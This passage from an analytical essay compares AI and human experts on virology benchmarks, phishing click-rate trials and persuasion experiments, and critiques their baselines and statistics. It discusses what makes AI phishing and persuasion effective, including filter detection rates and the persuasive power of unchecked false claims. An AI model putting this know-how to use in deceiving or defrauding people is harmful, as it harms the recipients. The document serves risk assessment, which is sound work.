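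A frozen baseline is worse, because it preserves answers from whichever AI people were using at the time. If experts average 60 on their own, but 30% of them pasted answers from the hypothetical AI at the start of 2024, when it scored 40, the measured baseline is 54 and the AI appears to pass the experts seven months early. If the AI was already better than the experts when they copied from it, it appears to pass them late instead.

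People who use AI well can also outperform both unaided humans and the AI alone. On one very hard general exam, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI scored 28%, while the best AI alone scored 21%. If participants like these used AI in a supposedly unaided baseline, an AI that had surpassed every unaided person could still appear worse than humans.

Asking people not to use AI sometimes helps. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among the 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid it. But *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites a crowdsourcing study in which up to 24% used AI despite such a request. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who crowdsource data. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, 41 had expected it, and about three quarters of those 41 had taken precautions.

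Most of this evidence concerns crowd workers, and researchers who study experts can supervise them more closely. Liu and colleagues took screenshots while their biologists worked and compared the biologists' answers with AI-generated ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that their novices had little reason to cheat, because most of those taking the written tests were on site and earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. That is plausible, but the lack of a bonus also gives people less reason to try hard.

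Experts may also refuse to take part in a study that bans AI. METR (2026) ran an experiment in which software developers did some tasks with AI and some without, and found that more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed. If this continues, AI-free baselines will increasingly come from experts who are still willing to work without AI, and they may not be typical.

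### The Virology Capabilities Test

These choices have practical consequences in virology, where the Virology Capabilities Test is among the three most common public benchmarks in leading developers' assessments of biological risk, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The test's makers describe its human baseline in SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*.

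SecureBio recruited virologists at a scientific conference and by email. Recruits needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience and averaged just under six years. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who wrote it, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, most with an image.

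For the baseline, virologists answered questions in the areas they had named as their own specialties. AI Frontiers adds that they hadn't written or reviewed the questions. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each and could use any resource except AI or colleagues. Matching questions to specialties sets a demanding standard for the AI, but it relied on the virologists judging their own strengths correctly.

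The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in spring 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to each of them.

The scoring partly explains why specialists averaged only 22%. In the format that Zhang and colleagues describe, each question has between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every correct one. A hypothetical person who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently, would get a seven-statement question right 21% of the time (0.8⁷). At 89% per statement, the score would be 44%. So a fairly modest improvement in judgement could double the test score, which would make the lead look bigger without changing who is ahead.

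The test also gives a real counterpart to the invented example at the start of this section. The first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024. By April 2026, the pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and outperformed every virologist who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. Moving from the median expert to the best one delayed the crossover by about two years. (Beam's 52%, mentioned earlier, isn't directly comparable. *Beam Model Technical Report* covers only the questions without images.)

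Nobody has reported AI overtaking a team of virologists, and a team might do much better than an individual. Each answer key represents a consensus among a few experts, and SecureBio found that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying it. It attributes the AI's success to training on the writing of the whole field, which is similar to consulting many people. SecureBio says virologists constantly ask colleagues for help in the laboratory, but those taking the baseline test were not allowed to. That rule makes sense for measuring one person's knowledge, but it makes the test a poor guide to whether AI has overtaken a working laboratory.

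The answer keys could become a problem as models improve. SecureBio noticed a few cases where AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and asks how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard. If the experts are wrong in some of those cases, a better model would lose marks for giving the correct answer.

A written test also doesn't measure practical skill, such as keeping cells alive or noticing that a procedure is going wrong. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a laboratory for eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference well within what chance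 could produce.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial tested novices using models from mid-2025, so it can't show how today's AI would compare with a professional in the lab. But models of that generation already beat most virologists on the written test, and they still didn't give novices a large practical benefit.

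### Should the conditions be equal?

Someone worried about misuse might consider fairness irrelevant. An attacker won't limit the AI to half an hour, take away its tools or let it try only once, so a test that sets any of these limits to make the contest even could miss a real danger.

Burnell and colleagues favour testing a whole AI system with its built-in tools, because people won't use a stripped-down model. This is mostly right, and the difference in cost is a reason to also allow the AI more attempts than the expert. On *TasteVal*, an average attempt cost $282 for the best AI and $9,123 for an expert, so one expert attempt costs as much as about 32 AI attempts. If an AI succeeds at a task only 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts. An expert who succeeds half the time would therefore do better than the AI if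 each had one attempt, but worse if each had the same budget.

That calculation assumes that the attacker can recognise the successful attempt and that failures have no consequences. Both assumptions are reasonable for cracking a password on one's own computer, for example, but much less so for breaking into a network, where each failure might alert the defenders, or for laboratory work, where each failure uses up weeks and materials.

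A realistic comparison has to remove artificial limits on the human experts as well as the AI. Someone who hired a virologist wouldn't forbid phone calls to colleagues or demand an answer within 30 minutes, and the virologist would probably use AI too. If only the AI's limits are removed, it will appear to match the experts earlier than it would in an equal contest or in the real world.

Realistic conditions also make it harder to interpret the date when an AI matches or overtakes experts. If the price of running an AI halves, it gets twice as many attempts on the same budget and could overtake the experts without becoming any more skilled. That change would matter to an attacker, and a government would want to know about it, but it would mislead someone trying to measure the growth of AI skill. *TasteVal* sensibly gives both sides the same computing budget, deadline and coding assistant,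 and publishes what each attempt cost, so readers can work out how the comparison would change if the AI had as much money to spend as the experts.

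## Phishing: does a crossover measured by clicks hold up?

Phishing is one of the few harmful skills that researchers can test directly on real people. They send an email whose link leads somewhere harmless, such as a survey, and record the click-through rate, the share of recipients who click. One company reports that AI overtook its professionals on this measure in early 2025. A small academic trial found that AI and human experts did equally well, and a much larger one, published in 2026, found that people did far better.

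### Hoxhunt's three rounds

Hoxhunt trains its clients' employees by sending them simulated phishing emails. Its *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) describes three rounds in which AI competed with the company's red team, professionals who imitate attackers to test defences. The recipients came from a pool of about 2.5 million users, and the measure was the share of recipients who clicked.

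| Round | AI system | Clicks on AI emails | Clicks on human emails | AI compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT, single prompt | 2.9% | 4.2% | 31% less effective |
| November 2024 | Purpose-built agent | 2.1% | 2.3% | 10% less effective |
| March 2025 | Refined version of the agent | 2.78% | 2.25% | 24% more effective |

(Hoxhunt also gives the last figure as 23.8% and 23.3%, which is why some accounts say 23%. The click rates in the table work out at 23.6%.)

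The agent's lead of 0.53 percentage points in the final round, in March 2025, is unlikely to be luck. The agent sent 70,000 emails in each of the last two rounds. Hoxhunt doesn't give the number of human emails, but if it was similar and the clicks were independent, the 95% interval for the lead is roughly plus or minus 0.16 percentage points.

The AI's lead is less clear in meaning because the agent had two jobs. Sometimes it wrote a new email using context about the recipient, and sometimes it improved an email that a person had already written. Hoxhunt reports one figure for both, so part of the AI's score reflects human work. The company also kept refining the agent between rounds and mentions no similar effort to improve the human emails. None of this makes the click rates wrong, but Hoxhunt built the AI, employed the people who wrote the competing emails, and profits if customers worry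 about AI phishing, since the page advertises the same agent as part of its training product.

The starting point, with AI behind humans, has outside support. SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows* cites a 2023 IBM test in which a human-written email got a 14% click rate and an AI-written one got 11%, a relative gap of about 21%. IBM used ChatGPT prompts, much as Hoxhunt did that year.

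Hoxhunt advertises a 55% improvement in AI relative to its red team. The AI went from 31% less effective than the humans to 24% more effective, which is a difference of 55 percentage points. Its effectiveness as a ratio to theirs rose from 0.69 to 1.24, an increase of 80%.

AI emails drew a slightly lower click rate in 2025 than in 2023, 2.78% against 2.9%, while the human rate nearly halved. Either number could therefore give the false impression that AI emails drew far more clicks in 2025. Hoxhunt warns that the 2023 rates aren't comparable with the later ones and prefers the ratio between AI and humans. The ratio is a sensible measure if whatever lowered the click rates affected both kinds of email equally. But Hoxhunt found in 2023 that its training protected people especially well against AI emails, so a better-trained group of recipients would make the AI look worse even if its writing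 stayed the same. The change between November 2024 and March 2025 is easier to interpret because the human rate barely moved, while the AI rate rose by about a third.

The date of the crossover also depends on the recipients. In November 2024, the AI was better than the red team at fooling novices, but the red team did much better against people with more than six months of training. By March 2025, the AI was at least as effective at every skill level. With the same AI and red team, a company of new employees would therefore have seen the crossover earlier than a company of veterans.

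### When did the lines cross?

A straight line through the first two rounds would have put the crossover in about September 2025. The AI gained 21 points on the humans in 20 months, or 1.05 points a month. At that pace, it would have closed the remaining 10 points in another nine and a half months.

In the third round, in March 2025, the AI was 24 points ahead. A straight line between the second and third rounds rises 34 points in four months, or 8.5 a month, and crosses zero around the turn of the year, a little over a month after the November round. The forecast would have been about eight months late, so a security team that relied on it in November would have expected most of a year's warning but had only a few weeks.

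Measuring the gap in percentage points would have given a much better forecast. The humans' lead shrank from 1.3 points in March 2023 to 0.2 in November 2024. Extending that line puts the crossover in about March 2025, only two or three months after it happened. But this was partly luck, because a gap in percentage points shrinks when both click rates fall by the same proportion. If the AI had remained 31% less effective than the humans, the drop in the human rate to 2.3% would still have cut the gap to about 0.7 points. So around half of the apparent progress came from recipients clicking less on both kinds of email.

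Also, neither line is much of a trend, because each has only two points, one from a chatbot answering a single prompt and the other from an agent built for the job. Nobody could have predicted from the 2023 result when Hoxhunt would build the agent or how quickly the company would improve it. The interpolated date has a similar weakness, because one good update could have moved the agent from behind to ahead on any day between the two rounds.

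### Equal click rates in a small trial

Academic researchers have a less obvious stake in the result, but they have far fewer people to test. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of sending emails to 112 participants. Ordinary phishing emails had click-through rates of 19% to 28%, and emails written by GPT-4 had rates of 30% to 44%. Emails that people wrote by hand, following a set of rules for writing phishing emails, had rates of 69% to 79%, so humans were well ahead of GPT-4 alone at that point. When GPT-4 was combined with those rules, rates ranged from 43% to 81%.

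Several of the same researchers ran a new trial in 2024 with newer models. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to its target, on 101 people randomly assigned to four groups. The click-through rate was 12% for an adapted spam email, 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked and sometimes edited. The paper describes AI as performing "on par" with the experts.

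The groups were small. Thirteen of the 24 people in the human-expert group clicked, and the percentages for the AI group correspond to 14 of 26. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.542 × 0.458 / 24 + 0.538 × 0.462 / 26) ≈ 0.14

so the 95% interval runs about 28 points either way. The AI emails could have been much worse than the human one or much better. The 90% interval, which is the one that matters for parity, extends about 23 points either way. Getting it within 5 points would take about 540 people per group, even if the observed rates were identical.

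The trial is much better evidence that AI emails beat ordinary spam than that they match emails written by human experts. AI emails had a click rate 42 percentage points higher than spam, give or take 23. The researchers planned for about 100 to 125 participants because they assumed a large effect. That sample size suits a comparison with spam but is far too small to establish parity between two good emails.

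The human baseline was also a single email, which the researchers wrote themselves and sent to everyone in the human-expert group. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes a field experiment on 7,225 undergraduates in which one of eight emails got a 37.3% click rate, compared with an average of 13.3%. If the choice of email can nearly triple the click rate, a second email by the same experts could easily have scored far above or below 54%. The 28-point interval doesn't include this variation between emails, and adding more recipients wouldn't fix that.

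The single email also had a formatting error, which affected the link in 11 of its 24 copies. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with only five of the other 13 (38%). Against the error-free copies alone, the AI would have led by about 15 points, with an interval of roughly 33 points either way. The exact match at 54% therefore depended on including the faulty copies, though Heiding and colleagues point out that the higher click rate for those copies may be chance.

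The AI also had more information. It researched each recipient and wrote to them individually, while the experts wrote one message broad enough for a group of students and researchers. The comparison is realistic if experts rarely have time to research everyone, but it favours the AI as a test of skill. When the study's researchers timed themselves doing the AI's whole job by hand, they took about 34 minutes per person, so they could have written 24 individual emails in two working days.

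Treating the two trials as consecutive rounds would put a crossover, or something near it, in 2024. Between them, the human rate fell from at least 69% to 54%, while the AI rate rose from at most 44% to 54%. If those ends of the ranges are the right ones to compare, the gap closed more because the human rate fell than because the AI rate rose. The fall doesn't mean that experts had become worse at phishing, because the recipients and the human emails had both changed.

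### How 14 clicks became a headline

The 54% figure is now much better known than the trial behind it. Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2025) gives click-through rates of 54% for phishing emails automated with AI and 12% for ordinary ones, in a passage on how phishing had changed over the past year. The paragraph's endnote cites the November 2024 preprint of the Heiding trial, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Without checking the endnote, a reader could reasonably assume that Microsoft, which screens five billion emails a day, had measured the rates itself.

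A shorter Microsoft summary prints the 54% in large type beside statistics from the company's own monitoring. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* then repeated the figure in its coverage of Microsoft's report. The university trial, Microsoft and the security press all rely on the same 26 people, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Microsoft's passage also leaves out the 54% for human experts. Without it, AI seems to make phishing 4.5 times as effective, although the trial found that a careful human email did just as well.

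The 54% click rate is also not a good estimate of how often people fall for AI phishing in everyday life. The participants had signed up for a study and knew it would send them targeted marketing emails. Even the spam had a 12% click rate, though the researchers had expected under 5%. Hoxhunt's agent had a click rate of 2.78% when it wrote to employees in phishing training.

### A larger trial with personal emails on both sides

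Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, compared emails tailored to individuals by AI with emails tailored by people, a comparison the Heiding trial lacked. They sent emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its phishing awareness training. The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for AI-personalised emails and 24.2% for human-personalised emails.

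On this evidence, there had been no crossover in personalised phishing, since the click rate for people's emails was 2.4 times that for AI's. Writing personal emails by hand is slow, so the human group was presumably much smaller, which would make its 24.2% click rate less certain. Generic emails did about equally well whether a person or an AI wrote them. That fits the Heiding result fairly well, because the experts there also wrote one email for everybody. AI may have caught up with people at writing generic phishing emails but still be behind at personalised ones.

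However, the AI in this trial was deliberately modest. Czybik and colleagues imagined an attacker who avoids commercial AI services to stay hidden, so they used only open models on their own machines. They didn't tune the models, and gave them only information from the first five web search results for each person's email address. They describe the outcome as a conservative lower bound. The Heiding trial used leading commercial models, and its research tool also had each person's university and field. The two trials therefore differ in both the strength of the AI and the effort of the humans, and we can't tell which explains the different result.

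Other large trials have compared AI with less specialised writers. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Bethany and colleagues emailed about 9,000 people at a large university and found AI emails as effective as those by communications professionals. Communications staff write persuasively for a living, but they don't normally write phishing emails, so matching them is a lower bar than matching a red team. Weinz and colleagues used a still lower bar, traditional phishing, in a trial on almost 37,000 employees. According to Czybik and colleagues, the trial found that AI emails sometimes outperformed traditional phishing.

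Some newer research doesn't measure clicks. *Engineered Persuasion* (September 2026) showed people simulated AI phishing emails and asked what they would do. The participants knew what the emails were, and "click intention" meant choosing the survey option to open the link, which the paper notes is not observed clicking. The study can help researchers understand what makes an email believable, but it can't show when a crossover happens.

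All of these trials tested models much weaker than the best ones available at the end of 2026. Current models would probably do better in the same trials, and might plausibly beat experts who write to individuals. The trials don't establish that they do, or when AI first did.

### What a click leaves out

A click is only the middle of an attack. The email first has to get past filters, and after the click the victim still has to do something costly, such as typing in a password. For each kind of email, let D be the share that reaches the inbox, C the share of delivered emails that people click, and Q the share of clicks that lead to a loss. With subscripts A for AI and H for humans, the AI's overall effectiveness relative to the humans is

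(D_A / D_H) × (C_A / C_H) × (Q_A / Q_H)

Phishing trials estimate only the middle ratio, which was 1.24 in Hoxhunt's March 2025 results. If AI emails were 10% less likely than human ones to be delivered, and clicks on them were 10% less likely to lead to a loss, the product would be 1.24 × 0.9 × 0.9, or almost exactly 1, and the AI would have no lead. If AI emails did better than human ones on those two ratios, the crossover would come earlier than the one measured by clicks.

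Filters could easily make a difference that large. The Heiding trial excluded emails that filters had blocked in pilot testing, because the researchers wanted to measure people's reactions. All the excluded emails were ordinary phishing emails meant for the control group, so that group's 12% click rate overstates how often people click on ordinary phishing per email sent.

The same paper tested AI models as email filters. At a threshold of 50% suspicion, GPT-4o flagged 15% of the AI emails from the trial and 55% of a set of expert-written ones. If a company had used it to screen its mail, 85% of the AI emails would have arrived, compared with 45% of the experts'. If the emails that arrived had equal click rates, the AI would have been nearly twice as effective per email sent. The set had only nine expert emails, so this is more an illustration than an estimate.

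Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged every email in both groups, so a company that used it to filter mail would have had no clicks on either. It raised no false alarms, but the researchers tested it on only 18 legitimate emails. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 15%, and few offices would accept losing that much real mail.

Whether employees report a phishing email also affects how much damage it does, because the security team can then delete it from other inboxes and block the link. Suppose that 3% of recipients click one email and half report it, while 2% click another and hardly anyone reports it. The first gets more clicks, but the second could do more damage because it stays in inboxes. Hoxhunt tracked both reports and clicks, but its published comparison of AI and humans covers only clicks.

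The steps after the click are the least understood. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimates of how often a click leads to a payoff for the attacker, so their economic analysis uses rates from legitimate marketing, between 0.6% and 7.9%. They apply the same rates to AI and human emails. That is reasonable when no data exist, but the true rates could differ. A very convincing email might draw clicks from cautious people who then notice something wrong on the next page, or it might leave them more trusting. The researchers hope to study these later steps and to run trials with many times more participants.

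## Persuasion: does AI's lead survive stronger human opponents?

Persuasion researchers have worked much harder than phishing researchers to find strong human opponents for AI. A phishing trial can use as little as one email as its human comparison, whereas persuasion studies published between 2025 and 2026 progressed from ordinary survey participants to world champion debaters. The best AI models now beat all of these groups in text conversations. Their lead disappeared only when researchers made them write as slowly and briefly as a person, so the conclusion that AI is more persuasive depends heavily on whether that is the fairer test.

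### Ordinary people, then paid ones

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran 600 online debates with 900 participants. Each person debated either GPT-4 or another participant for about ten minutes on a question such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and argued the side the researchers assigned. In half of the debates, the opponent also saw six facts about the person, including age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate, and the researchers measured how far they moved towards the opponent's side.

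With the personal data, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the debates that had a winner. This figure is a conversion of the study's main estimate, which is that GPT-4 raised the odds of higher agreement by 81.2%:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

The 95% interval for the change in odds runs from +26% to +161%, so GPT-4's share of wins could be between 56% and 72%. Without the personal data, the estimate was +22%, with an interval from −16% to +77%, so GPT-4 could have been slightly worse than ordinary people or much better.

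The gap between GPT-4 with the personal data and GPT-4 without it is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The paper originally concluded that the data made the difference, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, which removed the significant result. A much larger project, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), also suggests that personal data adds little. It tested 19 AI models on almost 77,000 people in the UK. Personalisation added 0.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, while conversations without it moved people by 8.5 points.

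The human opponents in the GPT-4 debates were also weak. They argued for sides they may not have believed in, and nobody paid them extra for winning. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to end the debate more convinced of the side they had argued for, so the human opponents' arguments usually backfired.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers to ten two-option questions. During the quiz, a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them by chat to choose an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with humans, a lead of 7.6 points (interval 4.7 to 10.6). The lead was 10.3 points when the assigned answer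 was wrong and 3.5 when it was right. Human persuaders got quiz takers to choose the right answer 85% of the time when assigned it, which left the AI less room to do better.

A second model, DeepSeek v3, beat the human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers, by 34.7% to 28.2%. Its overall lead of about 3 points could have been due to chance. The researchers compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first experiment instead of having it compete with people directly.

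The AI's lead also shrank within a single quiz session. Claude started about 13 points ahead of the humans, lost roughly a point per question, and was about 4 points ahead by the tenth. DeepSeek started 7 points ahead and ended about level. Most of the decline came from questions on which the AI argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 60.5% of the time after it had argued for a wrong answer and they had stayed confident of the right one, compared with 72.6% otherwise. They didn't penalise human persuaders in the same way. A one-question quiz would therefore have made Claude's lead look much larger than a longer quiz would.

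### Tournament winners, debaters and canvassers

The paid persuaders in the quiz were ordinary people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much more skilled persuaders. The researchers, several of whom work at AISI, released the paper in June 2026 and revised it in November. It reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

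In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy stances from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a human or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the stance again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the effects below are changes in agreement relative to that group.

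| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Effect of humans (points) | AI's lead (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top 10% | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about £8 per conversation for results; 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour; same prizes; about £8.50 per conversation for results; 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
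| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; same prizes; issues supplied 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a four-round tournament. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy stances to argue, and every other group had to use the same ones. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

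AI's lead over random laypeople was nearly 80% larger than its lead over elite debaters, so a study that tested only laypeople would have greatly overstated AI's lead over skilled opponents. But even the low end of the interval for its lead over the debaters is 3 points, and AI won on all ten issues.

The canvassers had the most professional experience and the highest hourly pay, yet they did about as well as the selected laypeople. The canvassers had no paid research time or practice, and they presumably work mostly by speaking rather than writing. Experience in a related job may be a poor predictor of skill at the tested task. Choosing biologists by their CVs had the same problem.

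A few people could be more persuasive than AI even if the average person isn't, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below AI's 13.9 in those experiments. The estimates cover 275 people, because 43 debaters took part twice.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds because debaters held only about 18 conversations each in the first experiment. That makes individual averages very noisy, so the statistical model pulls each estimate towards the group's average. It detected no differences in skill among the elite debaters. Without the model's adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce about 16 even if everyone were exactly as good as AI. A person who reliably beats AI could exist, but these data give no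 sign of one.

The experiments also don't show when AI overtook the debaters, because it was already ahead when the experiments began in October 2025. Earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues allow a rough guess. In a similar design, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved attitudes by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. If the debaters had scored the same 8.3 points at those earlier dates, AI would have been level with them in about August 2024 and clearly ahead by March 2025. But the two projects used different issues and control groups, and the debaters had picked issues that suited them, so the true date could easily be several months earlier or later.

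### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues next tried to close the gap by coaching the human debaters. Of those invited back, 43 returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the AI would have said in their place at any point.

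Afterwards, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. They moved attitudes by 1.0 point more (interval −0.5 to +2.5), so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 (interval 2.5 to 5.7). The 6.0 differs from the 4.6 in the table because it compares the debaters only with AI's results in the same experiment, while the table uses AI's average over three experiments. Since the debaters improved by only a point, about half of the narrowing seems to have come from AI doing slightly worse in the second experiment.

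Eight hours is not much coaching for debaters with an average of nearly nine years of competitive experience. A longer programme could help more; chess players have had decades to learn from computers that beat them. But the debaters would have to improve four times as much as they did just to match the AI models in the second experiment, and newer models have since replaced those.

Limiting the AI's speed and length worked much better. Elite debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, some participants therefore talked to an AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about as much as a debater. This AI's lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6.

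This result comes much closer to demonstrating parity than the 54% tie in the phishing trial, where the interval was 28 points either way. The 90% interval is about 1.4 points either way, so a researcher who had fixed a margin of 2 points in advance could claim parity, but with a margin of 1 point the result would be inconclusive.

The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters, who were the strongest human group. If it was as persuasive as they were, it moved people by nearly 10 points, almost 3 more than the professional canvassers did. The canvassers took part in a different experiment, so this comparison is less certain, but it suggests that AI may be more persuasive than many professionals even at human speed.

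### Which comparison is the right one?

The comparison without the speed limit is the right one for judging how AI will affect elections or fraud, because campaigns and scammers would not make an AI wait a minute and a half before each reply.

The equal-speed comparison is a better test of skill. If AI beats champions at full speed but draws with them at the debaters' speed, its advantage probably comes from presenting more material rather than from choosing much better arguments or reading people more shrewdly. Over six replies, AI would write about 1,800 words and a debater about 320. "AI is more persuasive than the best debaters" is true of these chats, but people may hear it as a claim about eloquence or psychological insight, and the evidence for that is poor.

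The distinction also affects predictions about spoken conversation. The debaters managed about 34 words a minute, including reading and thinking time. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a debater could say around 240 words in 95 seconds, not far short of AI's 294. An AI on the phone would have to talk at about the same pace to be understood. If AI's lead comes from the volume of text, it should shrink a lot in speech. Hackenburg and colleagues leave speech to future research. They also cite studies in which video added little to the persuasiveness of political messages, which is a reason not to expect a human face or voice alone to make much difference.

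The unrestricted comparison wasn't fully realistic for the humans, either. To keep out AI-written text, the software disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A professional who works by text can keep a file of prepared answers and paste them in. Allowing pasting might close some of the gap without slowing the AI.

### More facts, whether or not they are true

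Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than humans because it makes more factual claims per conversation. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how far people's views moved. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI's remaining advantage over humans was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

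The coaching result fits this account surprisingly well. The researchers found that persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 went with a gain of 4.2 points for AI. At that rate, the debaters' 54% increase should have added

4.2 × ln(1.54) / ln(37/12) ≈ 1.6 points

They gained 1.0, well within the margin of error.

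However, the researchers never varied the number of claims on its own. Slowing the AI changed its speed, message length and number of claims together. Participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower for strong arguments and for how much they had learned, but also 6 or 7 points lower for making them feel understood and for being enjoyable to talk to. The relationship across 13 group averages is strong, but groups that make more claims could also differ in other ways.

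One of those differences is that participants rated the slowed AI 7.5 points higher for human-likeness, which could itself have made it less persuasive. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), every participant chatted with an AI, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people regard an AI's opinion as fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it. Salvi and colleagues similarly found that people who believed they had debated an AI moved further towards its side, though that result is only a correlation. Part of the apparent effect of speed may therefore come from people realising that a partner who produces 294 words in a second is an AI.

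Claims didn't have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims a persuader made predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at just 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied.

Pushing AI to be more persuasive can make it less accurate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60% when researchers told it to rely on facts instead of tactics such as storytelling, probably because a model asked for lots of facts runs out of good ones. In the 2026 experiments, accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the humans.

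Tom Stafford, a psychologist quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), sees fact-based persuasion as "good news for human reasonableness". That is better news than AI winning by flattery or threats. But responding to evidence protects people only if the evidence is mostly true, and these participants couldn't check whether it was.

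Developers may be able to do more about this than listeners can. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies, presumably because few accurate facts support them. Someone who controls the model's instructions can leave that one out, so it helps most when the developer builds it in.

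### Donations, and what is left months later

Persuading people to give money is harder than changing their answers on a survey. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against 18 canvassers from the same fundraising firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation about the charity, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

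AI raised the share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points relative to the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6. AI's lead of 14.7 points (interval 11.3 to 18.1) amounts to about 15p more per person. More people donated after talking to AI, and those who donated gave more.

The paper describes AI as more than three times as effective, which is correct but imprecise. The canvassers' effect could have been as low as 1.5 points or as high as 11.6, so the true ratio might be anywhere from about two to ten. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that the result is also overstated because decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to real donations. That seems right, since people are probably more relaxed about giving away 50p they received a few minutes ago than about setting up a monthly payment. Securing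 larger or regular gifts may also require skills that this test didn't measure.

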